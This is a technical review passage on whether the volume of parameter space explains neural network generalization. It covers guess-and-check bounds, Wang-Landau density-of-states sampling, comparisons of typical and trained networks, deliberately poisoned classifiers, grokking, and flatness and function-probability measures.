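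In deeper networks, the required data grows faster with width, because surplus units in one layer connect to the teacher's units in the next, and all those connections must be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving each unit an adjustable scale factor largely solves this. Setting one factor to zero switches off a whole unit, so the extra data required grows only in proportion to the width.

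Yakir Berchenko made a related argument in 2024 about a "naive algorithm" that, according to Pakman and colleagues, is equivalent to guess and check. In both arguments, simple functions have many more parameter settings than complicated ones, so a simple target turns up after relatively few draws. Both also use ln(1/*p*) in place of the number of parameters. But Berchenko's generalization results, as Buzaglo and colleagues describe them, are for randomly drawn trees that compute yes-or-no functions. For deep networks, he discusses their bias toward simplicity.

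### Do the assumptions hold for ordinary networks?

The main assumption is that a small teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to explain the test errors of two standard image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For ResNet18, with an error of 30 percent, the teacher could have one eighth as many channels (groups of units that share weights) per layer and about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50, with an error of 25 percent, it could have one twentieth as many channels and about 159,000 parameters. Both calculations assume weights with only four possible values. These teachers would have to label every image correctly, which no known network of any size does, even for MNIST. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that training might fail to find such a teacher even if it exists. They also extend the result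 to teachers that make some mistakes, but a low test error then requires much more data.

The restriction to a fixed list of weight values matters because a continuous distribution usually has zero probability of producing one exact function. For continuous weights, Buzaglo and colleagues cover only networks with one hidden layer, and they require the training examples to lie some distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. For inputs drawn from a Gaussian, that distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than with a fixed list.

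Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove this restriction for ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly between −*M* and *M*. They let each copied weight vary within an interval narrow enough that the outputs barely change. Strongly negative biases switch off the surplus units, so their outgoing weights can take any value. The copies then fill a positive volume. If a network of width *w* and depth *d* approximates the target closely, a random network of width *W* and depth *D* that fits the training data has error at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms.

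Those omitted factors can be large. Suppose a network with two hidden layers of eight units approximates the target, and the random network has two hidden layers of 64 units. With 64 inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.1, the general formula gives an error bound of about 49,000/*n*, multiplied by a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The random network has only about 8,400 parameters, so the bound here is worse than an estimate based on counting parameters. The bound is more useful for showing how the error changes with *n* than for estimating the error of a particular network.

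Madhow and Wang also allow wrong labels in the training set, which the random network must fit along with the right ones. Their bound on the error then cannot fall below roughly the network's width times the fraction of wrong labels. For a width of 64, 2 percent wrong labels would push the bound above 100 percent, so it is useful only when wrong labels are very rare.

These theorems give an amount of data that is enough for random draws to do well. Gradient descent may need far less, so none of the theorems shows that random draws match it.

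### Where width hurts and depth helps

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves a contrary result for matrix factorization, in which a network represents a table of numbers as a product of matrices and has to recover the whole table from partial information. As the matrices get wider, tables found by guess and check become no better than chance on the missing information, but as the number of matrices grows, these tables become nearly perfect.

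A two-by-two table with one missing entry illustrates why. If the matrices are very wide, each entry of their product is the sum of many random terms, and the four entries are almost independent. Fitting the three known entries then gives almost no information about the fourth. A product of many small random matrices, however, stretches one direction far more than any other, so its rows are nearly proportional to each other. If the first row is 1 and 2 and the second row begins with 3, the missing entry must be close to 6.

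Depth therefore helps when the true table also has nearly proportional rows, meaning it is close to rank one. For other tables, a bias toward such rows would lead to wrong answers. Gradient descent can produce a similar bias that doesn't depend on volume. Madhow and Wang cite earlier work showing that gradient-based methods, combined with particular loss functions, tend to find low-rank solutions.

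These results don't match the experiments on images, where width didn't affect Peleg and Hein's randomly drawn networks and depth made them worse. The theorems describe very wide or very deep products of matrices, while the experiments used ReLU networks with at most nine layers. The targets differ too, since there is no reason for the difference between a 0 and a 7 to resemble a table of rank one. So the matrix result shows that guess and check can fail where gradient descent succeeds, but it doesn't predict how more width or depth will affect an ordinary network.

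Peleg and Hein's experiments are the most direct evidence about ordinary networks, but their main limitation is how little data they used. The gap between 82.8 and 96.3 percent was measured with 16 images, and it could shrink as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues found that the gap generally does shrink with more data. They used a method from statistical physics to reach 600 images, in networks whose weights are all 1 or −1.

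## Counting networks by training and test performance

Guess and check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen training examples because networks that fit by chance are rare. Physicists have the same problem with rare arrangements of atoms, and one of their methods also works for neural networks. It estimates the density of states *g*(*A*, *Q*), the amount of parameter space in which a network has training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*. If every weight is either 1 or −1, *g* is the number of networks with those accuracies, and its sum over all *A* and *Q* is 2ᴺ for a network with *N* weights. For continuous weights, *g* is a volume.

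To test the volume hypothesis, researchers find the test accuracy at which *g* is largest among networks that fit the training data. Suppose a million of these networks get 70 percent of the test images right and a thousand get 90 percent right. A network drawn at random from them would have a 99.9 percent chance of scoring 70 percent. If networks trained by gradient descent regularly scored 90 percent, volume alone could not explain their accuracy.

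### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Wang and Landau published the standard method for estimating *g* in 2001. A walker moves through parameter space while a table holds the current estimate of *g* for each combination of training and test accuracy. Every estimate starts at 1. For binary networks, Pakman and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Propose a change to the network, such as flipping a few randomly chosen weights.
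2. Calculate the changed network's training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, *g*_old/*g*_new), where *g*_old is the estimate for the current accuracies and *g*_new the estimate for the proposed ones.
4. Multiply *g* at the walker's current accuracies by a factor *f*, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to the count of visits there. Do this even if the walker rejected the change.
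5. Check the visit counts from time to time. When they are nearly flat, for example when the lowest is above 80 percent of the average, reset them to zero and replace *f* with its square root.

If the estimates were already correct in the example above, the walker would accept every proposed move from a 70 percent network to a 90 percent one, but only one in a thousand proposed moves back. The walker rarely reaches a 90 percent network but also rarely leaves one, so it spends equal time on both kinds. If the estimate for an accuracy is too low, the walker visits that accuracy too often, and each visit raises the estimate until the visits even out. Lowering *f* makes these corrections smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped after taking the square root of *f* about 17 times, when each visit changed *g* by less than 0.001 percent.

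The algorithm gives only ratios between values of *g*. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) obtained actual counts for binary networks by covering every possible number of training errors and scaling the total to 2ᴺ. Listing the networks one by one would take too long. A single-layer network with 100 binary weights has about 10³⁰ settings, which would take more than 10¹³ years to list at one per nanosecond. Mele and colleagues counted networks only by their training errors, so their results don't show how well the networks that fit the training data generalize.

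A single walker takes too long for larger networks. Replica exchange instead uses several walkers, each covering a small range of accuracies that overlaps with its neighbors' ranges. Two walkers occasionally swap networks, which helps a network stuck in one range move on through another. Pakman and colleagues used four or six walkers. In one case, the walkers covered test accuracies of 62 to 65.9 percent, 64 to 67.9, 66 to 69.9 and 68 to 71.9. The researchers then shifted the four curves of ln *g* up or down until the overlapping parts agreed.

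### Molecular dynamics for continuous weights

Random proposals ignore the slope of the loss, which is easy to calculate for continuous weights. The molecular-dynamics variant uses it. It treats the weights as the positions of particles and pushes them toward combinations of loss and accuracy where the current estimate of *g* is low. Let *S* be the estimate of ln *g*, which physicists call the entropy, *x* the logarithm of the training loss and *y* the test accuracy. Each weight *c* then accelerates at

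d²*c*/d*t*² = −(∂*S*/∂*x*)(∂*x*/∂*c*) − (∂*S*/∂*y*)(∂*y*/∂*c*)

The walker keeps adding a small bump to *S* at its current loss and accuracy, which drives it away from combinations it has already visited. The bumps eventually shrink, as *f* does in the original algorithm. Friction and random kicks keep the average speed of the weights steady.

Accuracy has no usable slope, because it jumps whenever an answer changes from wrong to right. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a smoothed version from *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A clearly right answer counts as almost 1, a clearly wrong one as almost 0, and a tie between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one as one half.

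Ge Zhang, a co-author of both papers, had earlier used random proposals on very small networks in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022). The table lists the space in which each study counts networks. Each study gives equal weight to every setting in its space, so none uses the Gaussian distribution from which training often starts.

| Study | Allowed weights | What the study records |
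|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Between −2/√*W* and 2/√*W*, where *W* is the number of units per layer | Training loss or accuracy, and test accuracy |
| Mele and colleagues | 1 or −1 | Training errors |
| Yang and colleagues | Between −2/√*W* and 2/√*W* | Training loss, and test accuracy or test loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | Within different limits for each layer, or any weights whose squares add up to 900 | Training loss and smoothed test accuracy |
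| Pakman and colleagues | 1 or −1 | Training accuracy and test accuracy |

### Small networks where typical solutions do better

Zhang trained networks on a two-class spiral task similar to the swiss roll, with 20 training points per class. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units, for a total of 116 to 258 parameters. Zhang trained 100 copies of each network with Adam and compared their average test accuracy with that of typical networks, which is the average over all allowed parameter settings with the same training loss. Typical networks scored 83 to 87 percent, while the trained networks scored 71 to 78 percent.

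However, Zhang's trained networks were a weak baseline. They were trained with a single learning rate (the size of the training steps) and no random batches. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 2,000 raised their accuracy by 2 to 4 points and narrowed the gap from 11–12 points to 9–11.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the spiral and extended it to house prices, MNIST digits and a polymer dataset. At the same low training loss, the most common networks had equal or better test performance than those found by gradient descent. The paper calls this the high-entropy advantage. Its gradient descent baseline was stronger than Zhang's, and Pakman and colleagues describe it as highly optimized SGD.

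The advantage faded as the networks got wider and had largely disappeared at 1,000 units per layer, or about a million parameters. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), still presents volume as an explanation for why networks generalize. But networks used in practice are usually wide, so the result for wide networks matters more. Volume could still account for good generalization if typical wide networks generalize only as well as trained ones, but it can't be the whole explanation if they generalize worse as width increases further.

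### Memorizing and generalizing networks

Zhang and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data quickly but does well on new data only much later. They trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind language models) on arithmetic modulo 67, where only the remainder after division by 67 counts, so 60 + 10 gives 3. The network trained on half of the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers.

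One explanation for the delay is an entropy barrier. If very few networks lay between the memorizing and the generalizing ones, training would take a long time to find a path between them by chance. Rubin and colleagues had earlier described grokking as a transition of this kind, based on experiments with two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues mapped the density of states for two tasks that show grokking, *x* + *y* and *x*² + *y*. They found no such barrier, since at low training loss the volume did not dip between low and high test accuracy.

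They conclude that training is slow because the network settles slowly, like a glass formed when a liquid cools too fast to crystallize. Their map is good evidence against a barrier between the two accuracies, but weaker evidence that the path between them is easy, because networks with the same loss and accuracy can be far apart in parameter space. Rubin and colleagues also used different networks and data, so both results could be correct.

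On both tasks, typical networks generalized much better than networks that Adam had trained to the same loss. This was partly because the trained networks reached a low loss before they generalized, and they caught up later. When Zhang and colleagues held the overall size of the weights fixed, which largely prevents grokking, typical networks had only a slight advantage, and it didn't clearly depend on width. On a third task, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, neither trained nor typical networks generalized. Some rare settings reached about 20 percent test accuracy, compared with 1.5 percent for guessing.

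These are total volumes; the local volume around a single network can shrink during grokking, as the next section describes.

Zhang and colleagues also built an optimizer, WanD, that adds bumps based on training loss alone. On *x* + *y*, it reached high test accuracy in about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as Adam, but with almost no delay between memorizing and generalizing. This fits the idea that seeking out larger volumes helps, but WanD also adds random noise to the weights, which could have the same effect. The researchers tested it only on arithmetic, where it was sensitive to its settings and became unstable near the end of training.

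Mapping even these small transformers takes a lot of computation. The map for *x*² + *y* needed 80 million updates, at about 100 GPU-hours per million. The researchers stopped when the map no longer changed much, which is a looser test than requiring roughly equal numbers of visits across the map.

### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Typical networks did better than trained ones in Yang and colleagues' experiments but worse in Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference, so they varied it from 30 to 600 images. The images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Both datasets have ten classes.

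Their base network had 75,958 binary weights. A deeper network had an extra convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one had twice as many hidden units and 151,862 weights. For gradient descent they used BinaryConnect, which stores a continuous value for each binary weight so that small updates can accumulate. The table compares the test accuracy at which networks that fit the training data are most common with the average test accuracy from full-batch gradient descent.

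| Dataset and network | 30 images: typical / trained | 300 images: typical / trained | 600 images: typical / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
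| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap fell from 30.2 points at 30 training images to 13.5 at 600. Every gap in the table shrank between 30 and 300 images, as did every gap between typical networks and small-batch SGD. The density curves also narrowed with more data, so networks that fit the training data differed less in test accuracy.

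The trend is less consistent from 300 to 600 images. On MNIST, the deeper network's gap widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points for full-batch gradient descent and from 6.5 to 7.1 for SGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap to SGD widened from 7.3 to 8.4 points for the base network and from 6.1 to 6.8 for the deeper one. These four exceptions, out of twelve comparisons, may be noise, since the trained networks' accuracy often varied by several points.

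Percentage points also make the trend look stronger than it is, because the largest possible gap between the two methods shrinks as both approach 100 percent accuracy. On MNIST, typical base networks made 1.7 times as many test errors as trained ones at 30 images, but 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. For every network on both datasets, typical solutions for 600 images were still less accurate than gradient descent's solutions for 300.

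Testing larger training sets would take a very long time. The longest run, for the wider network with 600 MNIST images, took 645 hours (almost four weeks), with nearly a billion steps per walker. To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a band about 10 points wide around the peak. They therefore know which of the networks that fit the training data are most common, but not what share of all networks fit it.

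### Whether dataset size explains the conflict

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent far outperforms typical networks when data are scarce, and that typical networks approach its performance as data increase. They describe Peleg and Hein's training sets as small and Yang and colleagues' as large. But Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical networks with only 40 spiral points and with only 250 MNIST images. In Pakman and colleagues' MNIST experiments, typical networks trailed full-batch gradient descent by 26 to 30 points at 30 images and by 8 to 17 points at 300. Typical networks did not outperform gradient descent in any of their comparisons. Dataset size clearly matters within their experiments, but it can't by itself explain why the two earlier studies disagree.

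Yang and colleagues' networks had far fewer parameters per training example. Zhang's spiral networks had about 3 to 6, while Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 2,500 at 30 images and 127 at 600. Adding data without changing the network lowers this ratio, so Pakman and colleagues' main trend could come from either the extra data or the lower ratio.

In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied a simpler model, a classifier that separates two classes with a single flat boundary. They proved that, when there are many more parameters than examples, almost all such classifiers that fit the training data perform about equally well on new data. Their performance depends on how clearly the classes differ and on the ratio of examples to parameters, not on the total number of examples.

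Suppose there is one example for every 100 parameters and the signal strength, which measures how clearly the classes differ, is 1. Chen and El Alaoui's equations then imply that a typical classifier that fits the training data has a cosine of about 0.008 with the ideal direction, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfect. Averaging the training examples, after reversing those from one class, gives a direction that also fits the data and has a cosine of about 0.1. The typical classifier does worse because the data leave most directions unconstrained, and its random components in those directions add noise to its answers. Gradient descent on this problem only adds multiples of the training examples, so it doesn't add new random components in the unconstrained directions.

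In simulations with 3,000 parameters, gradient descent beat the typical classifier at every tested ratio of training examples to parameters, up to one example per parameter. The gap disappears as the ratio rises further. This could explain why typical networks catch up with gradient descent, but not why they overtook it on the spiral.

In Pakman and colleagues' results, the base network with 300 images and the wider one with 600 both have 253 parameters per example, so their gaps should be about equal if only this ratio matters. This is a rough check, because the networks also differ in width. Against full-batch gradient descent, the gap was 16.6 points for the base network and 11.9 for the wider one on MNIST, and 14.4 and 11.5 on Fashion-MNIST. Against SGD, the wider network had a smaller gap on MNIST but a larger one on Fashion-MNIST, at 11.7 points compared with 7.3. More data may therefore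 help even at a fixed ratio, although the difference in width could also play a part.

Widening a network raises the number of parameters per example, but it also changes what gradient descent can find. In matrix factorization, where guess and check fails at large widths, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* cites a guarantee for gradient descent that improves with width. The error bound only halves when the width increases a hundredfold. Yang and colleagues' fading advantage fits this pattern. So do five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons with SGD, in which the gap was larger for the wider network than for the base network. Against full-batch gradient descent, the gap was larger in only three of six.

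The studies disagree about how width affects generalization in typical networks. Wider ones generalized worse in Zhang's experiments, about equally well in Peleg and Hein's, and slightly better in five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons. Zhang calls the first result counterintuitive and does not explain it.

**Binary weights** may put typical networks at a particular disadvantage. In a single-layer network with binary weights, typical solutions are isolated, meaning that small changes to the weights cause training errors. According to *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023), practical algorithms instead tend to find dense clusters of solutions, and these solutions differ from typical ones in their error on new data. *Understanding the computational difficulty of a binary-weight perceptron* (2019) notes that researchers believe these clusters generalize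 well.

Isolated solutions could also distort the count. A walker restricted to networks with at most five training errors might never reach some groups of fitting networks, and several walkers could miss the same groups. But binary weights can't account for the whole conflict, because Peleg and Hein also found a gap with continuous weights.

Poorly tuned training makes typical networks look better by comparison, which probably explains part of Zhang's early result. It is less likely to explain the result of Yang and colleagues, who tuned their baseline. Pakman and colleagues report one learning rate for all their networks. Their SGD results varied by as much as 10 points and were worse than full-batch gradient descent in 16 of 18 cases, so better tuning might well raise them. That would widen the gap between SGD and typical networks and sharpen the conflict with Yang and colleagues.

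Pakman and colleagues compare networks that make no training errors, whereas the studies that favor typical networks compare networks with equal training loss. A trained network can reach a low loss just by growing its weights, even if its decision boundary passes close to the training points. The sampled networks can't do this, because their weights must stay within fixed limits. They reach a low loss only if their outputs separate the classes clearly, and such networks probably generalize better.

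When Zhang and colleagues gave trained and sampled networks the same overall weight size, the typical networks' advantage nearly vanished, which supports this explanation. But the same change also removed grokking, so the result doesn't isolate the cause. A direct test would compare trained and typical networks by both criteria on the same task. Zhang and colleagues came close to this with the spiral, for which they also calculated the density of states at 100 percent training accuracy, but they compared trained networks only with typical ones of equal loss.

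## Whether networks with larger measured volumes generalize better

Networks with larger measured volumes generalize better in some comparisons and worse in others. Most of the results fit the explanation that the volume around a network shrinks as the network absorbs more information from its training data, whether or not that information helps with new data. Volumes are small both for a network that has memorized wrong labels and for one that has learned from a thousand times as many correct labels.

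### Poisoned networks

Ordinary training rarely produces bad solutions, so researchers have to make them on purpose. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* did this by adding a second term to the usual loss. This term is low when the network misclassifies a separate poison set from the same source as the training images. A large enough network can make both terms almost zero by classifying the training images correctly and the poison set incorrectly. The larger the share of poison examples in each batch, the worse the network does on new data.

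Bad solutions were easy to find. Huang and colleagues took the network from every tenth pass of an ordinary training run on the swiss roll task and continued training it with the poison term switched on. Each time, training reached a bad solution close by.

A dataset of house-number photographs includes 531,000 extra images, which are useful for poisoning. An ordinary network classified 97.1 percent of the test images correctly, and a poisoned one only 28.2 percent. Both networks classified every training image correctly, and they had the same architecture, starting weights and other training settings. The measured volumes around networks that generalized well were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around networks that generalized poorly. At intermediate levels of poisoning, volume fell along with test accuracy.

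A small difference in width can produce a gap this large. The paper's CIFAR-10 network has 269,722 parameters. If the house-number network has the same number, making the radius about 9 percent longer in every direction multiplies the volume by 1.089^269,722, or about 10^10,000.

Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned ConvNeXt also had a smaller volume than the ordinary one at the end of training, even when they measured volume on clean training images. They consider this the best test of volume as a practical tool, because accuracy on those images would not distinguish the two networks.

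### Volume during training

Until about step 30,000, the poisoned ConvNeXt had a larger volume than the ordinary network, although it did worse on the training, validation and poison data. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison term slowed its learning at first. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's at about the time the gap between its validation and poison losses widened sharply.

Volume estimates for the language model Pythia 31M, made with and without a preconditioner, also fell during training, quickly at first and then smoothly. Language models normally get better at predicting new text as they train, so across the checkpoints of one run, smaller volumes go with better performance.

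Scherlis and Belrose had predicted both patterns. They expected volume to fall as a network learns, except perhaps when it consolidates what it has learned. They also expected better networks to have larger volumes, but only among trained networks with low training loss. The early ConvNeXt result doesn't contradict the second prediction, because the two networks had not yet fit the training data equally well.

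If Pythia's weights grew during training, part of the decline may come from the Gaussian measure's penalty on large weights.

### Bad generalization or extra labels

A poisoned network does worse on new data, but it has also fitted more labels, and either could explain its small volume. The training and poison images come from the same source, so a network that labels the training images correctly and the poison images incorrectly has to store which set each image belongs to. This takes about one bit per image if the sets are equally large. If we interpret volume as description length, each extra bit halves the volume, so a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude corresponds to about 33,000 bits, or the set membership of 33,000 images. With 531,000 extra images available, this storage alone could explain the gap for house numbers.

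*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* separates the two explanations by adding correct labels instead of wrong ones. A network trained on more correctly labeled images fits more labels but generalizes better than one trained on fewer. Its volume should be larger if small volumes are a sign of bad generalization, and smaller if they are a sign of stored information.

In these comparisons, the networks that generalized better had smaller volumes. In one, the paper measured every volume using the loss on the same 60 handwritten digits. Networks trained on only those 60 digits had the largest volumes and a test accuracy of 67.5 percent. Networks trained on all 60,000 digits also fit the 60, but they had much smaller volumes and a test accuracy of 97.7 percent. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 19.7 percent for networks trained on 50 photographs and 52.8 percent for those trained on all 50,000. Again, the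 less accurate networks had larger volumes. The same pattern appeared for modular arithmetic and, less clearly, for the swiss roll.

This result counts against the idea that flat minima generalize better, but it supports the idea that training tends to find large volumes. All of these networks solve the same 60-digit problem, and training on 60 digits leads to the inaccurate networks with large volumes.

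Volume depends on whether the labels are correct as well as on how many there are. When images were added to a starting set of 6,000 digits or 5,000 photographs, wrongly labeled images shrank the volume more than a similar number of correctly labeled ones. Adding wrongly labeled images equal to about 3 percent of the original data was enough to reduce the volume noticeably, except in some CIFAR-10 runs.

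Stored information can also explain this difference. Suppose a network trained on 6,000 digits assigns a new digit's right label a probability of 95 percent and each of the nine wrong labels 0.56 percent. Learning the right label then takes only 0.07 bits, because the network already gave it a high probability, while learning a wrong label takes 7.5 bits, about a hundred times as much.

### Distance from the decision boundary

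Huang and colleagues attribute the link between volume and generalization to the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary. In their swiss roll experiment, the ordinary network's boundary stayed well away from the training points, while the poisoned network's boundary passed close to them and left many on small islands surrounded by the other class. Changing the weights slightly moves the boundary, so the points on the islands soon end up on the wrong side.

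This explanation also accounts for the reversal with small datasets. A large volume means that the boundary is far from the images used to measure the volume. That helps with new images only if they resemble the measured ones, and sixty digits are too few to ensure that they do. A network trained on only those digits can place its boundary far from all of them, whereas a network trained on 60,000 has to fit its boundary between many more images, some of which are close to the original 60.

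A boundary that generalizes well may also have to pass close to the data. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained networks on artificial two-class tasks and found that tighter decision boundaries could make the minima sharper even when the networks generalized perfectly. Huang and colleagues designed a task in which the natural solution is a circle between two rings of points. When they moved the rings close together, training no longer found the circle and produced irregular boundaries that stayed farther from most of the points. They didn't report volumes for this task, but the result shows how a preference for wide margins can lead to a worse solution.

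### A power law for image classifiers

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found a power law for digit classifiers that also held for other images and networks. When the paper measured each network on its own training set of *D* images, the largest radius was roughly proportional to *D*^α. For the basic digit classifier, α is −0.18, so training on ten times as many images shrinks its radius by about a third and its volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude.

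The table shows how the radius changes for other networks. Unless otherwise noted, they were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) minimizes the highest loss near the network's weights.

| Images and network | α | Radius after a tenfold increase in data | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy with all the data |
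|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic | −0.18 | 66% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, deeper | −0.18 | 66% | 66.7% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, basic, trained with SGD | −0.14 | 72% | 68.1% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, basic, trained with AdamW and SAM | −0.15 | 71% | 67.8% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 82% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, basic | −0.34 | 46% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 58% | 23.0% | 75.5% |
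| Fashion-MNIST, basic | −0.37 | 42% | 63.9% | 88.2% |

The paper lists exactly the same figures for the house-number dataset as for Fashion-MNIST, which is probably a copying error, so the table leaves them out.

The law covers a thousandfold range of dataset sizes, from 60 to 60,000 images for MNIST. The measurements on convolutional networks cover a smaller range because they leave out the full datasets. The paper leaves open whether the law continues beyond these ranges.

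According to the paper, networks and training methods that do better with little data tend to have exponents closer to zero. The convolutional networks fit this pattern, but most of the other accuracy differences on MNIST are less than one percentage point. The pattern doesn't hold between datasets. With 0.1 percent of the data, the Fashion-MNIST network is far more accurate than the basic CIFAR-10 network, yet its exponent is further from zero.

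Neither the swiss roll nor modular arithmetic showed a power law. With larger datasets, networks trained on the data used for the measurement sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on more data. In those cases, the networks with larger volumes generalized better. But the differences were about as large as those between random starting points, so this is weak evidence.

### Different training on the same data

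Networks with larger volumes tend to generalize better when the training data stay the same and only the training method changes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found that small batches led to larger volumes and higher test accuracy than large batches on a fixed set of MNIST images. SAM also led to larger volumes than AdamW alone, with modest gains in accuracy.

These gains may not come from the larger volumes. SAM is designed to find flat regions, so large volumes are expected whether or not they help. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* studied two-layer ReLU networks. Flatness provably leads to good generalization in some cases, but in others some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. Methods like SAM can still find good solutions in those cases, so something other than flatness must explain their success there.

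Comparing networks trained from different random starting points is a better test of volume itself, because the data and training method stay the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* trained networks from 50 starting points on each of four datasets: 1,000 and 11,000 MNIST images, and 50 and 800 swiss roll points. The relationship between volume and accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data. It was clearest for 11,000 images, and generally stronger where accuracy varied more between starting points.

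When the volume measurement also included images that the networks had not trained on, the more accurate networks tended to keep larger volumes. The method itself partly produces this result, because a network that does badly on the new images starts closer to the loss cutoff. A cutoff on the KL divergence would avoid this.

Theory gives some support for a link between flatness and generalization. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on error on new data, and the bound is lower near global minima with smaller learning coefficients. But a minimum with a smaller coefficient can still have a smaller volume around it at a given cutoff, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

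### Grokking

Grokking is the clearest case in which a network improves while its training data stay the same and its volume shrinks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* trained networks with one hidden layer on arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and volume fell substantially. Volume was already falling steadily before test accuracy began to rise. Training MNIST networks for longer changed their volumes only slightly, so long training alone doesn't explain the drop.

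Stored information doesn't explain this result well either. The paper cites compression experiments in which networks became simpler as they grokked. If simpler networks had larger volumes, volume should have risen. Scherlis and Belrose also thought this kind of consolidation might be an exception to the usual decline in volume. A simple method of calculation may need precisely tuned weights, which would make the low-loss region small even though the network is simple to describe.

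In the density-of-states experiments in the previous section, generalizing networks had the larger total volume on two similar tasks. Both results can be true, because generalizing solutions could fill many small regions while memorizing solutions fill fewer large ones. But the two studies used different networks, and neither measured both the total volume and the volume of individual regions.

### Random networks and different architectures

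In EleutherAI's experiments on random networks, neither larger weights nor extra layers reduced local volume, though both were expected to. Earlier work had found that both changes lead to more complicated functions, using other measures of complexity such as how well a network's outputs compress. EleutherAI tried one to five extra layers and five kinds of hidden unit, with 100 random networks for each setup.

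EleutherAI then trained networks on modular addition. Volumes generally fell during training, but they didn't predict which networks would learn to generalize. Networks with ReLU units and networks with GELU units, a smoother alternative, had similar local volumes, yet more of the GELU networks grokked. The final volumes also correlated poorly with how the networks learned.

These results are evidence against local volume as a general measure of complexity, but they don't rule out a link between total volume and simplicity. Networks of different depths are hard to compare because each added layer adds dimensions, and volumes in spaces with different numbers of dimensions are not directly comparable. Errors in the estimator could also hide real differences.

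### The probability of a function

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) uses a form of total volume instead. It defines a network's function as the list of labels the network gives to all the training and test images. The function's prior probability, *P*(*f*), is the chance that a network with random initial weights gives exactly those labels. Rescaling the layers doesn't affect *P*(*f*).

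A simple bound suggests why *P*(*f*) might predict generalization. If a function fits *m* random training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

[ln(1/*P*(*f*)) + ln(1/δ)]/*m*

Guaranteeing at most 10 percent error with 95 percent confidence from 500 training images requires a *P*(*f*) of at least 4 × 10⁻²¹. That is too small to estimate by drawing random networks, so Zhang, Reid and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which describe the outputs of random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. They needed a further approximation to calculate the probability of a list of labels from these processes.

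They compared *P*(*f*) with sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise within a tiny box around the trained network. One task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 500 training images, and the other was to tell cars from cats, with 5,000. In networks trained with SGD, test accuracy correlated closely with the logarithm of *P*(*f*) but only loosely with sharpness. When a basic network was trained with Adam, or when networks were trained on the digits with Entropy-SGD, a method designed to find wide valleys, test accuracy no longer correlated with sharpness but still correlated with *P*(*f*).

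Sharpness also changed when the network's function did not. After a digit network had fit all its training images, the researchers trained it for another 1,000 passes, and sharpness fell while *P*(*f*) stayed constant. When they rescaled the layers by a factor of 5.9 partway through, sharpness jumped at once, although the outputs were the same. Sharpness soon fell again with further training.

The experiment has the same weakness as the other poisoning experiments. Zhang, Reid and colleagues varied the networks' test accuracy by training them on extra images with wrong labels. Fitting those images made the networks' predictions on the test images both wrong and irregular, and irregular lists of labels have a low *P*(*f*). When a task's correct labels follow a regular pattern, *P*(*f*) and test accuracy are therefore almost certain to correlate closely. This correlation doesn't show that *P*(*f*)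 can be used to rank ordinary networks whose accuracies differ by a few points.

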